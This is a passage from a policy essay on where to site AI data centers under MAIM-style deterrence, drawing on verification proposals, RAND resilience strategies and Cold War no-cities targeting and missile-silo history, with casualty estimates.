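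Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both parts as "High," meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that each would take one to two years. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. The rating is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would pay for separate buildings or governments would require them.

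A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have its parties avoid housing AI chips alongside other chips, except those that support the AI chips. The paper concedes that operators often house them together now, and that separating them could be more trouble than inspecting a mixed site. The treaty would also let large data centers stay where they are, in private hands, under monitoring. A dedicated AI campus in a suburb would satisfy the rule but leave its neighbors in as much danger as before. A strike would also still cut off customers who rely on the AI services. And a building with no hospital records in it is easier to attack, so the objection to remote sites applies here too.

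Scher and Thiergart describe a finer kind of separation that could work inside a single building. Operators would wire the chips into groups of 128, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link would hinder training one model across many pods, because each pod must keep sending out corrections to the whole model, but it would have much less effect on answering users, which requires a pod to send and receive little more than text.

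Scher and Thiergart's worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per parameter, each pod has to send about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds during training, or 131 gigabytes per second. A pod serving users would need about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Newer training methods narrow the gap, so they also consider a pod that sends a hundredth of the data a hundred times less often, which lowers the training rate to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough to serve users but about a hundred times too slow for this kind of training. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so a switch would have to open a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

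Inspectors and cameras could check the wiring without seeing a company's code or data. An operator with thousands of ordinary customers could then show a rival that it was not training a large model. Showing that it was not running a fleet of AI researchers would be harder, because such a fleet uses chips much as a chatbot does. Much smaller pods, of four chips for instance, would make large models harder to train and to use, but they would also hamper the services that separation is meant to protect.

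### Making AI computing hard to knock out

In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack can absorb it and still respond. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND apply this idea to the period before artificial general intelligence, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. They want the United States to make its "AI ecosystem" more resilient and to find ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to deter conflict without disrupting American progress and to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

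Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, is more specific about resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He suggests that the United States could hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them against physical and virtual attack, harden them and build spare capacity. He also wants the country to prepare for disaster recovery and for running essential systems in "degraded modes". These preparations would help people who lose a service when a data center goes down, wherever they live, which moving data centers away from cities would not do. Outside the debate over superintelligence, *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, also supports spare capacity. It argues that overlapping regulation has concentrated the market and created single points of failure, and it recommends more data centers for redundancy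 and federal standards for their physical security.

These measures go against MAIM's advice not to fortify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its project while dismissing negotiations and earlier warnings, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Mazarr would count a bunker as a precaution, but a state following MAIM could treat it as one reason to attack.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that peace held because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM institutionalizes the first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is based on the features of AI and need not meet the conditions of nuclear deterrence. They also present it as a temporary arrangement, meant to last some years until states can move to one they can verify.

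The disagreement is about what a surviving AI project could do. A surviving missile force can punish an attacker, but it does not let its owner dominate everyone else. If a surviving AI project could produce superweapons, protecting it would alarm rivals far more than protecting missiles did. Protecting it looks much less threatening if it would only keep a country's industry and defenses running. Mazarr expects the milder outcome, and his case for hardening depends on it.

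A country that wants its AI computing to survive strikes has reason to build many data centers instead of a few enormous ones, and to harden or defend some of them. But dispersal can spread the danger to more towns unless every site is remote. Hiding AI chips among ordinary servers is worse for civilians, because a rival that suspects this will have reason to suspect every data center. Dispersal also makes it harder to check that AI data centers are kept away from civilians. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers with around 5,000 chips each might combine to train a large model, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites as well.

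According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, a dispersed industry would probably discourage an attack, but it would offer little protection from a government desperate enough to use nuclear weapons.

### Promising not to attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had already criticized MAIM days after its release, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They objected to the threat itself, calling it "unilateral and coercive", a phrase that Hendrycks and Khoja later quoted. Mazarr's later essay restates several of the paper's arguments. A government would have no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could use it to block the attack, so the threat might fail against the fastest racer. Each side would also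 study the other with near-paranoid suspicion, and the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would make this official doctrine. They could also work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would collect better intelligence on foreign AI programs and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He therefore puts resilience at the center of the plan, so that an attacker could not expect to get away with a strike.

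The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly across fields. Mazarr expects this partly because scientific discoveries need validating and new goods need manufacturing before they bring any advantage. No single moment would then give one country dominance or its rival a reason to strike. To show that governments share this view, he says that American officials believe they are ahead and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a long competition. He accepts that this could change if a sudden threshold appeared. The pledge would matter most in such a crisis, and current opinion in Washington and Beijing is a poor guide to how leaders would behave in it.

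If both governments kept Mazarr's pledge, their rivalry over AI would give them no reason to build data centers in a desert instead of a suburb. But a data center stays in place for decades, and a government can abandon a pledge overnight. People living beside a data center in a city would then be exposed to attack because planners had relied on the pledge. The pledge would also cover only attacks meant to stop AI progress. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in 2026 had other purposes, and a pledge between two great powers would not have prevented them.

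### Drawing the line earlier

David Abecassis proposes keeping the threat of sabotage but changing what would trigger it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he checks the scheme against seven conditions for deterrence. For example, a rival must be able to see when a state does something that would trigger sabotage, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the state hopes to gain.

MAIM's best-known red line, fully automated AI research, is hard for rival states to monitor. Developers hand over research to AI a little at a time, so no single step clearly crosses the line. A model built to be better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. If developers cannot predict this, foreign spies are unlikely to. MAIM's proponents want inspections to provide the missing information, but Abecassis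 finds the reasoning circular because a state needs a credible threat to obtain inspections and needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which he regards as a kind of blackmail.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers monitor training closely and can restart from an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. An operator that noticed such an attack on its chips could switch off the power before it spread. In the two tabletop exercises he describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed AI development, but he never saw development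 stop, even when players used missiles. He notes that the sample is small, and players in an exercise may well behave differently from governments.

If he is right, a state that expects either to dominate the world or to lose everything will not give up because of a delay. To deter such a state, the threat would have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, or a wider war, and building data centers far from cities would not protect civilians from either.

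He proposes placing the red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing in data centers. Both are easier for outsiders to observe than a model's abilities, and outsiders would have more time to respond to a violation. He acknowledges that such a regime would prevent advanced AI development altogether and delay some of its benefits.

A limit on concentration would apply wherever a campus was built, so moving an oversized one away from a city would not make it acceptable. Enforcement would still depend on a threat, though, and chip factories, many of them near cities in Taiwan, would become possible targets. The limit would also give cheaters a reason to spread their chips among small sites, perhaps in towns. Scher and Thiergart expect states violating a ban on large training runs to try something similar.

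### The reply from MAIM's proponents

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the earlier critics in September 2025, before Frelinger and Mueller published their strategy. On coercion, they say Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defense for aggression. In their view, pursuing total dominance is the coercive act, and threatening to sabotage that pursuit can be a proportionate way to keep a balance of power. This defense is reasonable when a rival really is seeking dominance, but not when the attacker has misjudged the project.

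Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They note that laws work with loose terms such as "reasonable". They also point out that the United States threatens a nuclear response to cyberattacks without specifying how destructive an attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid this way. This is weak evidence, since rivals have had other reasons not to attack the grid, including fear of a conventional military response. Vague red lines could also harm civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, a state would learn from early escalations that it had crossed a line, and one of those escalations could be a cyberattack on a power plant.

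The two sides partly agree on earlier red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that automated research may be too late a trigger, and say that inspections could then help states commit to lines with wider safety margins. They disagree with Abecassis about how to get inspections. He thinks a threat cannot work until states can see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. They also argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. The same argument counts against Mazarr's pledge, since a state that promises never to attack an AI project gives up its last means of stopping one.

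This answer leaves large data centers visible and unhardened until inspections reduce the need for sabotage, so there is still reason to keep them away from homes.

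## Whether Cold War targeting plans spared cities

The case for remote siting relies on the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that the superpowers built their missile silos and command posts away from cities. In 1962, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced a policy of sparing cities, known as "no-cities", but it covered where to aim weapons rather than where to build military sites. He began to back away from it within about a year. The Soviet Union never agreed to it, and many military targets on both sides were in or beside cities.

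### The war plan McNamara inherited

When McNamara took office, the American armed forces had just merged their separate nuclear plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes a report in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated that an attack by the full force would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, which did not yet have a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, adds that an attack using only the forces on two-hour alert would have caused about 80 million Soviet casualties, 37 percent of the population.

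According to the National Security Archive (2014), officials also briefed Kennedy in July 1961 on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack. In the scenario, the attack began with submarine missiles fired at American bomber bases and killed between 48 and 71 million Americans outright.

Analysts at RAND had been working on an alternative since the 1950s, as Fred Kaplan recounts in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). Bernard Brodie suggested that the United States might leave Soviet cities alone in its opening attacks, so that Moscow would still have something to lose. William Kaufmann later developed the idea into a detailed briefing that compared wars fought with and without attacks on cities. The Air Force liked it, partly because a strategy of hitting bases needed the Air Force. The Navy was arguing that a modest number of submarine missiles aimed at cities would deter anyone, but those missiles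 were too inaccurate to destroy hardened bases.

Kaufmann briefed McNamara early in 1961. That year, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara rejected what he called minimum deterrence, meaning a force that could destroy most of Soviet urban society after a Soviet attack but could not hit Soviet military forces. He argued that war might start by accident or deterrence might fail, and that the United States would then want to limit the damage and end the war on acceptable terms. It could do neither, in his view, with a force that could only destroy cities.

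### Cities as hostages

McNamara explained the new approach to NATO ministers in a secret address in Athens on 5 May 1962 and made it public on 16 June in a commencement speech at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. In the abridged text that Air Force Magazine printed as *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), he told the graduates that the main objective in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population".

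Under the plan, if the Soviet Union attacked NATO, the United States would strike back at bomber bases, missile sites and other military targets. It would hold a second force in reserve, protected well enough to survive and still able to destroy Soviet cities. Soviet leaders would know that their cities were intact and that attacking American ones would lead the United States to destroy them, which would give them a reason to attack only military targets or to stop. McNamara called this "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities". The plan continued the hostage logic that Schelling described after a war had started.

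For this to work, the reserve had to survive for days, and leaders had to be able to control it throughout. McNamara therefore cared a great deal about protected command posts and communications, and came to prefer missiles to bombers. Bombers on the ground were soft, concentrated targets, and commanders had to send them off early or lose them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a secret compilation of McNamara's views, quotes a February 1962 speech in Chicago in which he proposed to use nuclear forces "as a bargaining weapon", by threatening further attack.

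The staff also pointed out that the strategy's success depended largely on telling the enemy as much as possible about American capabilities and intentions, and on the enemy then acting out of rational self-interest. The Ann Arbor speech therefore helped carry out the strategy by describing it to the enemy.

### What the estimates assumed

At Athens, McNamara gave the ministers casualty estimates for a hypothetical war in 1966. If the Soviet Union attacked only military targets, the United States might lose 25 million people and Western Europe somewhat fewer. If it attacked cities too, the United States might lose 75 million and Western Europe 115 million. His staff had prepared fuller figures that February in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962). The table gives their estimates of deaths, in millions, for a war started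 by the Soviet Union. The ranges for Soviet deaths cover warning times in the West from zero to fifteen minutes.

| Targets on both sides | United States | Western Europe | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military targets and cities | 75 | 115 | 65–75 |
| Military targets only, ground bursts | 56 | 85 | 21–33 |
| Military targets only, air bursts over unprotected ones | 25 | 15 | 10–21 |

Sparing cities would have saved 50 million American lives in the best case, but only 19 million if the Soviet weapons exploded at ground level, where they throw up far more radioactive dust. The low estimate of deaths that McNamara took to Athens therefore assumed that the attacker would both avoid cities and set its weapons to explode in the air. Ground bursts work better against missile silos and runways, so a Soviet planner had a military reason to use them.

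The analysts also assumed that about 80 percent of Americans and Soviets would have improvised shelter from fallout. Without that shelter, they wrote, casualties would rise by 50 to 80 percent, depending on the kind of attack. Applying that increase to the low American figure gives roughly 38 to 45 million deaths in a war that spared every city.

In both military-only cases, the United States held back its newest submarine missiles for bargaining at the end of the war. The analysts calculated that firing them at Soviet cities would kill another 30 to 35 million people, who served as hostages in that bargaining.

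### Why the doctrine faded

Soviet leaders had little reason to accept McNamara's offer. In 1962 they had far fewer long-range weapons than the United States, and most of those were poorly protected, so they would probably have lost a war confined to military targets. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, accused McNamara in the Soviet army newspaper of trying to draw up rules for nuclear war and called the strategy suicidal. Four years later the Joint Chiefs' staff wrote that they knew of no Soviet response to the offer, presumably meaning a diplomatic one. Lawrence Freedman, in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981), treats the doctrine's dependence on Soviet cooperation as a basic weakness.

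Critics in Moscow and elsewhere also suspected that Washington planned to strike first. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's 1993 biography of McNamara, explains that a force built to hit missiles and bombers on the ground is most useful before the enemy launches them, so the critics asked why Washington would wait.

American estimates suggested that a first strike would still have been a catastrophe for the United States. *Consequences TN War 1961*, an analysis of a thermonuclear war that the United States starts against alerted Soviet forces, assumed that 2 intercontinental missiles, 45 submarine missiles and several hundred bombers and shorter-range missiles would survive or escape. It estimated that about 47 million Americans would die if Nikita Khrushchev used these against Western cities with ground bursts. The February 1962 study put American deaths at 62 million if the United States attacked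 without warning and the Soviet Union retaliated only against cities. These estimates gave Washington a good reason not to strike first, but Soviet leaders, who could see the American missiles, could not see the estimates.

The allies had other objections. Britain had its own nuclear bombers and France was building some, and at Ann Arbor McNamara had described weak national nuclear forces as "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility". A week later he had to explain that he had not meant Britain's. Many Europeans also worried that the Soviet government would be less afraid to attack Western Europe if it was sure of keeping its own cities, at least at first. According to the estimates, a war fought strictly against military targets, with ground bursts, would kill 85 million Western Europeans, 1.5 times the number of Americans it would kill.

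The doctrine gave the Air Force an argument for buying more weapons. Counterforce targeting sets no obvious limit on their number, because every new Soviet missile is another target that may need several American warheads. Shapley reports that in the budget for fiscal 1964 the generals asked for more Minuteman missiles, the B-70 bomber and its reconnaissance version, and Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile for ground targets, which McNamara doubted would work. According to Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), McNamara's staff had told the Air Force by early 1963 to stop using no-cities to justify its requests.

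Kennedy did not mention sparing cities in his address on the Cuban missile crisis on 22 October 1962, four months after McNamara's Ann Arbor speech. He warned that the United States would answer any missile launched from Cuba with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union.

McNamara moved to a standard called assured destruction, under which his staff calculated how much of Soviet society the United States could destroy after absorbing a surprise attack, rather than how many Soviet weapons it could destroy. The State Department's *Editorial Note* cites two former Pentagon analysts, who put the requirement at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry, so the gain from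 each additional warhead fell quickly. Unlike counterforce, this standard gave McNamara a reason to stop buying more weapons.

By 1966 McNamara was telling Congress that the Soviet Union could cancel out any American effort to limit damage, and at lower cost. Even if the United States struck first, he said, it could not keep its deaths below some tens of millions. His staff had already estimated in 1962 that 400 warheads aimed at 100 hardened Soviet missile silos would destroy only 42 percent of them, even with fifteen minutes' warning. The Joint Chiefs' staff concluded that he had "outwardly fallen back" from the no-cities policy.

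Assured destruction was mainly a way to decide how many weapons to buy, and the actual war plans changed much less than the speeches. The revised plan that McNamara's staff drew up in 1961 and 1962 offered the president several kinds of attack, and it kept military targets at the top of the list long after McNamara had stopped talking about them. Ball and Scott Sagan, a political scientist who wrote *Moving Targets* (1989), both stress this difference between the speeches and the plans.

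### Limited options in the 1970s

Richard Nixon reopened the question in 1970 by asking Congress whether a president facing a nuclear attack should have no choice but to order the mass killing of enemy civilians. A Pentagon panel under John Foster, the department's head of research, worked on new plans, and in January 1974 Nixon signed a directive calling for smaller and more selective attacks. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst, defended the change in public. Ball's 1974 study *Déjà Vu* described it as a return to an earlier approach.

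The new plans had the same purpose as McNamara's. A limited strike would show resolve while leaving the enemy much to lose, and planners would withhold attacks on some targets, including cities, to encourage restraint. Officials began to say that the United States did not target population as such.

But the same directive told planners to prevent the Soviet Union from recovering quickly after a major war. The Pentagon turned this into a goal of destroying about 70 percent of the industry needed for recovery, and factories are mostly in cities. Jimmy Carter's 1980 directive put more weight on Soviet political and military leaders, many of whom worked in Moscow. A planner could follow both directives without intending to harm civilians and still target Moscow, a city of eight million people, with dozens of warheads.

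### How many targets were near cities

No public document gives a complete count of military targets by their distance from a city, but the available evidence suggests that many were in or near cities.

The most direct statement is a briefing on SIOP-62 that Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave Kennedy in September 1961. Sagan published the text in 1987. It said that an attack on military targets alone would still kill many millions of people, because of fallout and the location of many targets, so the restriction had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure". The Chiefs disliked having their plan split into parts, which is a reason for some caution. But in 1966 their staff considered a Soviet attack on the United States and wrote that it was unclear how the Soviet Union could destroy American bases without serious damage to American cities, or how anyone would tell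 an attack on bases from an attack on cities while it was happening.

Many major Cold War military targets were in or near cities. The headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, stood on the southern edge of Omaha. Bomber bases were at Fort Worth and Tucson, and the Navy's largest ports were in San Diego and Norfolk. The Pentagon is across the river from Washington, and the Soviet General Staff was in central Moscow. Even the bunker for North American air defense, which opened inside a mountain in 1966, is next to Colorado Springs. Both governments built reserve command posts in the countryside, such as Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, but these added targets without replacing the ones in the capitals. The missile silos are the best example for Hendrycks and colleagues, although planners had several reasons for putting them where they did.

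Target lists also suggest that many targets were in or near cities. A Strategic Air Command study from 1956, declassified in 2015, names more than 1,200 cities in the Soviet bloc and China. It assigns 179 aim points to Moscow and 145 to Leningrad, and it labels some targets in cities "population". The study predates the no-cities policy, and McNamara's planners were more careful. According to Ball, their options distinguished Soviet military targets near cities from those farther away. They would have had little need for that distinction if few targets had been near cities.

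The February 1962 study lists 1,607 aim points in the Soviet bloc, only 200 of them urban and industrial. The planners assigned these 200 points 510 of 4,364 warheads, about one in nine, and expected those warheads to destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space and kill between a quarter and a third of the population. Most of the weapons were therefore aimed at targets other than cities. The study doesn't record how many of the other 1,407 aim points were so close to a city that striking them would have harmed it anyway.

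Later evidence is similar. Ball cited an official American estimate from the late 1970s that attacks on military and industrial targets, without targeting population as such, would hit all of the 200 largest Soviet cities and about 80 percent of those with more than 25,000 people. Because the estimate includes industrial targets, it overstates how many cities would be hit by attacks on military sites alone. Kaplan reports in *The Bomb* (2020) that Pentagon civilians who examined the American plan at the end of the Cold War found nearly 700 weapons assigned to targets in and around Moscow.

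### Damage limitation or a fightable war

Defenders of no-cities could say that a war might start even if no one intended it, and that a government with only one possible response would be negligent. The difference between 75 million and 25 million deaths matters even if 25 million is optimistic. McNamara also saw an advantage in Soviet missiles that were harder to destroy, because Soviet leaders would then feel less pressure to launch them early in a crisis. This suggests he was not simply seeking a way to win.

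Opponents thought the doctrine made nuclear war look like something a country could fight. In *Our New Strategy*, his Saturday Evening Post interview with McNamara, Stewart Alsop presented the policy as "the alternatives to total war" and asked whether Americans had to choose between holocaust and surrender. Critics worried that readers could find this reassuring. Ball had a more practical reason to doubt that a limited war would stay limited. In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), he argued that the command posts, radars and communications needed for restraint would be among the first things to fail, because many were near targets and some were targets themselves.

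Neither view has been tested. Kennedy's threat over Cuba suggests that the doctrine did not make him casual about nuclear war, but he had held it for only a few months. The usability argument against remote siting is also untested.

### What carries over to AI data centers

The no-cities doctrine required that each side aim away from the other's population and that the targets be far enough from people for this to matter. Building data centers far from cities meets only the second requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest understandings between states about escalation and about not fortifying data centers, but they don't propose that attackers promise to spare bystanders. Their diagram of the escalation ladder also includes the power plants that supply data centers among the targets of physical attack, and a plant may serve a town as well.

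A rival could make such a promise on its own, for instance by declaring that it would never attack a power plant that homes rely on. McNamara's experience suggests that the other side might ignore the declaration or treat it as a trick. The rival would still give up little by keeping its promise. A state that wants to stop an AI project gains no military advantage from killing people who live nearby, and both sides' nuclear weapons already keep cities under threat, as McNamara's reserve was meant to do.

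Keeping the targets apart from people should also be easier than it was for the superpowers. A port needs a harbor and a workforce, and a general staff has to be near the government, but a data center needs few staff and its users can be anywhere. The weapons would also be conventional rather than nuclear, so a few kilometers of empty land would be enough. A one-megaton air burst wrecks most houses within about seven kilometers, so a nuclear strike on an air base on the edge of Fort Worth would have wrecked homes in the city too.

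The suspicion of a first strike that damaged the no-cities doctrine applies more strongly to MAIM. McNamara could say that he would fire at Soviet forces only after a Soviet attack, though many people did not believe him. Under MAIM, the attacker openly intends to strike first, before the rival finishes its project. Destroying a data center would not disarm the rival, as destroying its missiles might, so the rival would have less reason to fire its own weapons quickly. But it could not be sure that incoming missiles were aimed only at a data center, particularly if the same campus ran computing for its armed forces.

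A policy of sparing civilians did not keep cities off the target lists. In the 1970s, officials said that the United States did not target population as such, but its plans still called for destroying the industry needed for recovery. An attacker that finds it can only delay an AI project may also come to target cities, by adding chip factories, power stations and the developers' offices to its list. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

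## Missile fields placed to draw attack away from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the precedent of American missile silos. Most of these stood in thinly populated areas, and the Air Force recognized the advantage of that. But range, warning time and existing bases had more influence on where the silos went, and some silos surrounded mid-sized cities. The idea that silos would draw warheads away from cities came later, as a reason to keep them.

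### How the Air Force chose the sites

From the late 1960s the United States kept 1,054 long-range missiles in silos, of which 1,000 were Minutemen and 54 were larger Titan IIs. A Minuteman field had at least 150 silos, spaced several miles apart so that one warhead could not destroy two. Each field covered thousands of square miles, which ruled out densely settled regions regardless of any concern for civilians.

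According to the National Park Service, which looks after a former Minuteman site in South Dakota, the Air Force first considered Georgia, Texas and Oklahoma. Early Minuteman missiles then fell short of their intended range of 5,500 miles, so the Air Force looked farther north, closer to the Soviet Union. In 1960 it chose the plains around Great Falls, Montana, for the first field. This history suggests that keeping missiles away from people was not the planners' main concern.

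Later accounts give more weight to the empty land. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* lists three main reasons for the sites: the short route to the Soviet Union over the North Pole, the extra warning of missiles fired by submarines off the coasts, and the small number of people at risk. North Dakota Studies' *Air Force Bases*, a state history course, gives similar reasons and adds that the plains had room to spread the missiles out. Both were written for the public long after the decision. *To Defend and Deter*, a history of American missile sites that NICAP (2006) reposted, attributes the choice to the missile's range and the distance to its target.

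The Air Force also preferred to use existing bases, because they already had housing, runways and repair shops, so it attached each Minuteman field to one. Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, the center of a field of 150 silos, is only about 60 miles from Kansas City.

The Titan IIs fit the claim least well, because the Air Force put 18 of them around each of Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock. The silos were in the countryside, many of them tens of miles from the cities, but the bases that supported them were next to the cities. In 1980 a technician at a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, about 50 miles from Little Rock, dropped a socket that punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, though the warhead did not detonate. In the early 1960s the Air Force also had a dozen Atlas silos around Abilene, Texas, where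 OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campus now stands.

The Soviet Union is harder to judge because its planners published much less. It built many of its silos near railways, which carried the missiles, and one large field, at Tatishchevo, was about 40 kilometers from Saratov, a city of more than 800,000 people. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that both superpowers kept most of their silos out of big cities, but there is much less evidence that they did so mainly to spare those cities.

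### The sponge

By the 1970s missiles had become accurate enough to threaten silos, while submarines at sea remained very hard to find, so keeping missiles on land became harder to justify. *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*, a 2023 Scientific American article by the Princeton researcher Sébastien Philippe, explains how the Air Force turned the silos' vulnerability into an argument for keeping them. In 1978 General Lew Allen, the Air Force chief of staff, called the silos "a great sponge" that would absorb Soviet weapons.

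A missile silo can survive anything but a close hit, so an attacker has to assign at least one warhead to each, and probably two in case the first fails. The attacker cannot safely ignore the silos, because the missiles inside could reach its own territory in about half an hour. Warheads used on silos cannot be used on ports, factories or cities. If destroying all the silos takes enough warheads, the attacker may decide not to attack at all. James Mattis made this argument at his Senate confirmation hearing for defense secretary in 2017, saying an enemy would have to commit two, three or four weapons to each missile.

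How much of an attack the missile fields would absorb depends on the size of the enemy's arsenal and the accuracy of its warheads. The United States has 450 silos, 400 of which hold missiles. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Aiming two at each silo would take 900 of them, well over half. But a 2018 Arms Control Association paper, cited in a Common Dreams opinion article, estimated that a single Russian warhead might have a better than 98 percent chance of destroying a silo. Aiming one at each silo would take 450 warheads and leave 1,100 for other targets.

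The silos may also be empty when the warheads arrive. Scientific American reports that the Air Force keeps the missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, so that an attack cannot destroy them on the ground. A president who received a false alarm would have very little time to recognize it. The missile fields would take many warheads to destroy, but they also give their owner a reason to fire early.

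Supporters still have some grounds for saying that silo fields could save lives. In the 1970s the Pentagon calculated that a one-megaton warhead exploded above a military target near a populated area would kill between 50,000 and 100,000 people by blast alone. Philippe's modeling, described below, implies an average of about 3,000 deaths for each warhead that hits a silo. The two figures come from different decades and different weapons, but a warhead that hits a silo field probably kills far fewer people than one that hits a port. Silo fields save lives only if the attacker runs short of warheads, however. An attacker with 1,100 left could still destroy every large American city, and the strikes on the silos would then add fallout without having reduced the deaths in cities much.

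### Deaths downwind

An attacker has to explode its warheads close to a silo to destroy it. According to *Limited Nuclear War* (Drell and von Hippel, 1976), the explosion melts or vaporizes thousands of tons of soil and rock, which mix with radioactive material and rise about eight miles with the fireball. The larger particles come down within a day or so as fallout. Particles that take eight hours to settle in an average wind of 20 miles per hour land about 160 miles away.

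The greatest danger from fallout is gamma radiation from particles on the ground and roofs. A dose of about 450 rems over a few days kills roughly half of the people who receive it. The upper floor of a house lets in about a third of the radiation outside, and a good basement lets in a twentieth or less, so survival depends on where people shelter and for how long.

The physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel modeled an attack on Whiteman's 150 silos in which two one-megaton warheads exploded at the surface at each silo. With 20-mile-per-hour winds, the zone in which half the people indoors would die would stretch across Illinois to the Indiana border. With 60-mile-per-hour winds, it would reach Virginia. An attacker could reduce the fallout by exploding the warheads slightly higher, but would have to aim more precisely. The Pentagon calculated that, other things being equal, surface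 bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as air bursts.

The Pentagon's first estimates were much lower. In 1974, James Schlesinger had to persuade the Senate that a limited nuclear war would not kill huge numbers of civilians. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) reports that when senators asked him in March what he meant by relatively few casualties, he spoke of 15,000 to 25,000. But Drell and von Hippel quote him as suggesting "hundreds of thousands" in testimony that month. In September he returned with computer calculations that put deaths at about 800,000 if the Soviets attacked all 1,054 silos with one megaton each.

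The Senate asked the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on scientific questions, to check the figures. Its panel, which included Drell, found them much too low. The Pentagon had assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area and that people would stay sheltered for 30 days. It had also assumed a weak attack, when a Soviet planner who wanted to destroy the silos would have used more warheads. In July 1975 the Pentagon recalculated, assuming a heavier attack and somewhat poorer shelter. Two 550-kiloton warheads per silo would kill 5.6 million people and destroy only 42 percent of the silos. Two three-megaton warheads per silo would kill 18.3 million and destroy 80 percent, leaving more than 200 missiles to fire back.

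Later studies gave similar or somewhat lower totals, with wide ranges. All the figures in the table are for attacks on missile silos alone.

| Estimate | Attack | Deaths in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger, September 1974 | One 1-megaton warhead on each of 1,054 silos | 0.8 |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | Two 550-kiloton warheads on each | 5.6 |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | Two 3-megaton warheads on each | 18.3 |
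| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | Range of government studies from 1974 to 1978 | 2–20 |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | Two 500-kiloton warheads on each of about 1,000 silos | 2.4–15.0 |
| Philippe, 2023 | One 800-kiloton warhead on each of 450 silos | 0.34–4.6 |

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) does not try to choose a single best estimate of deaths, which depend on how high the warheads explode, how much of their energy comes from fission, the wind, the rain and the quality of shelter. An attacker controls only the first two. The wind alone could make casualties three times higher in one month than in another. The Office said that death tolls below 8 to 10 million required quite optimistic assumptions. It also found that adding attacks on bomber and submarine bases, many of them near cities, changed the total no more than these other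 uncertainties did.

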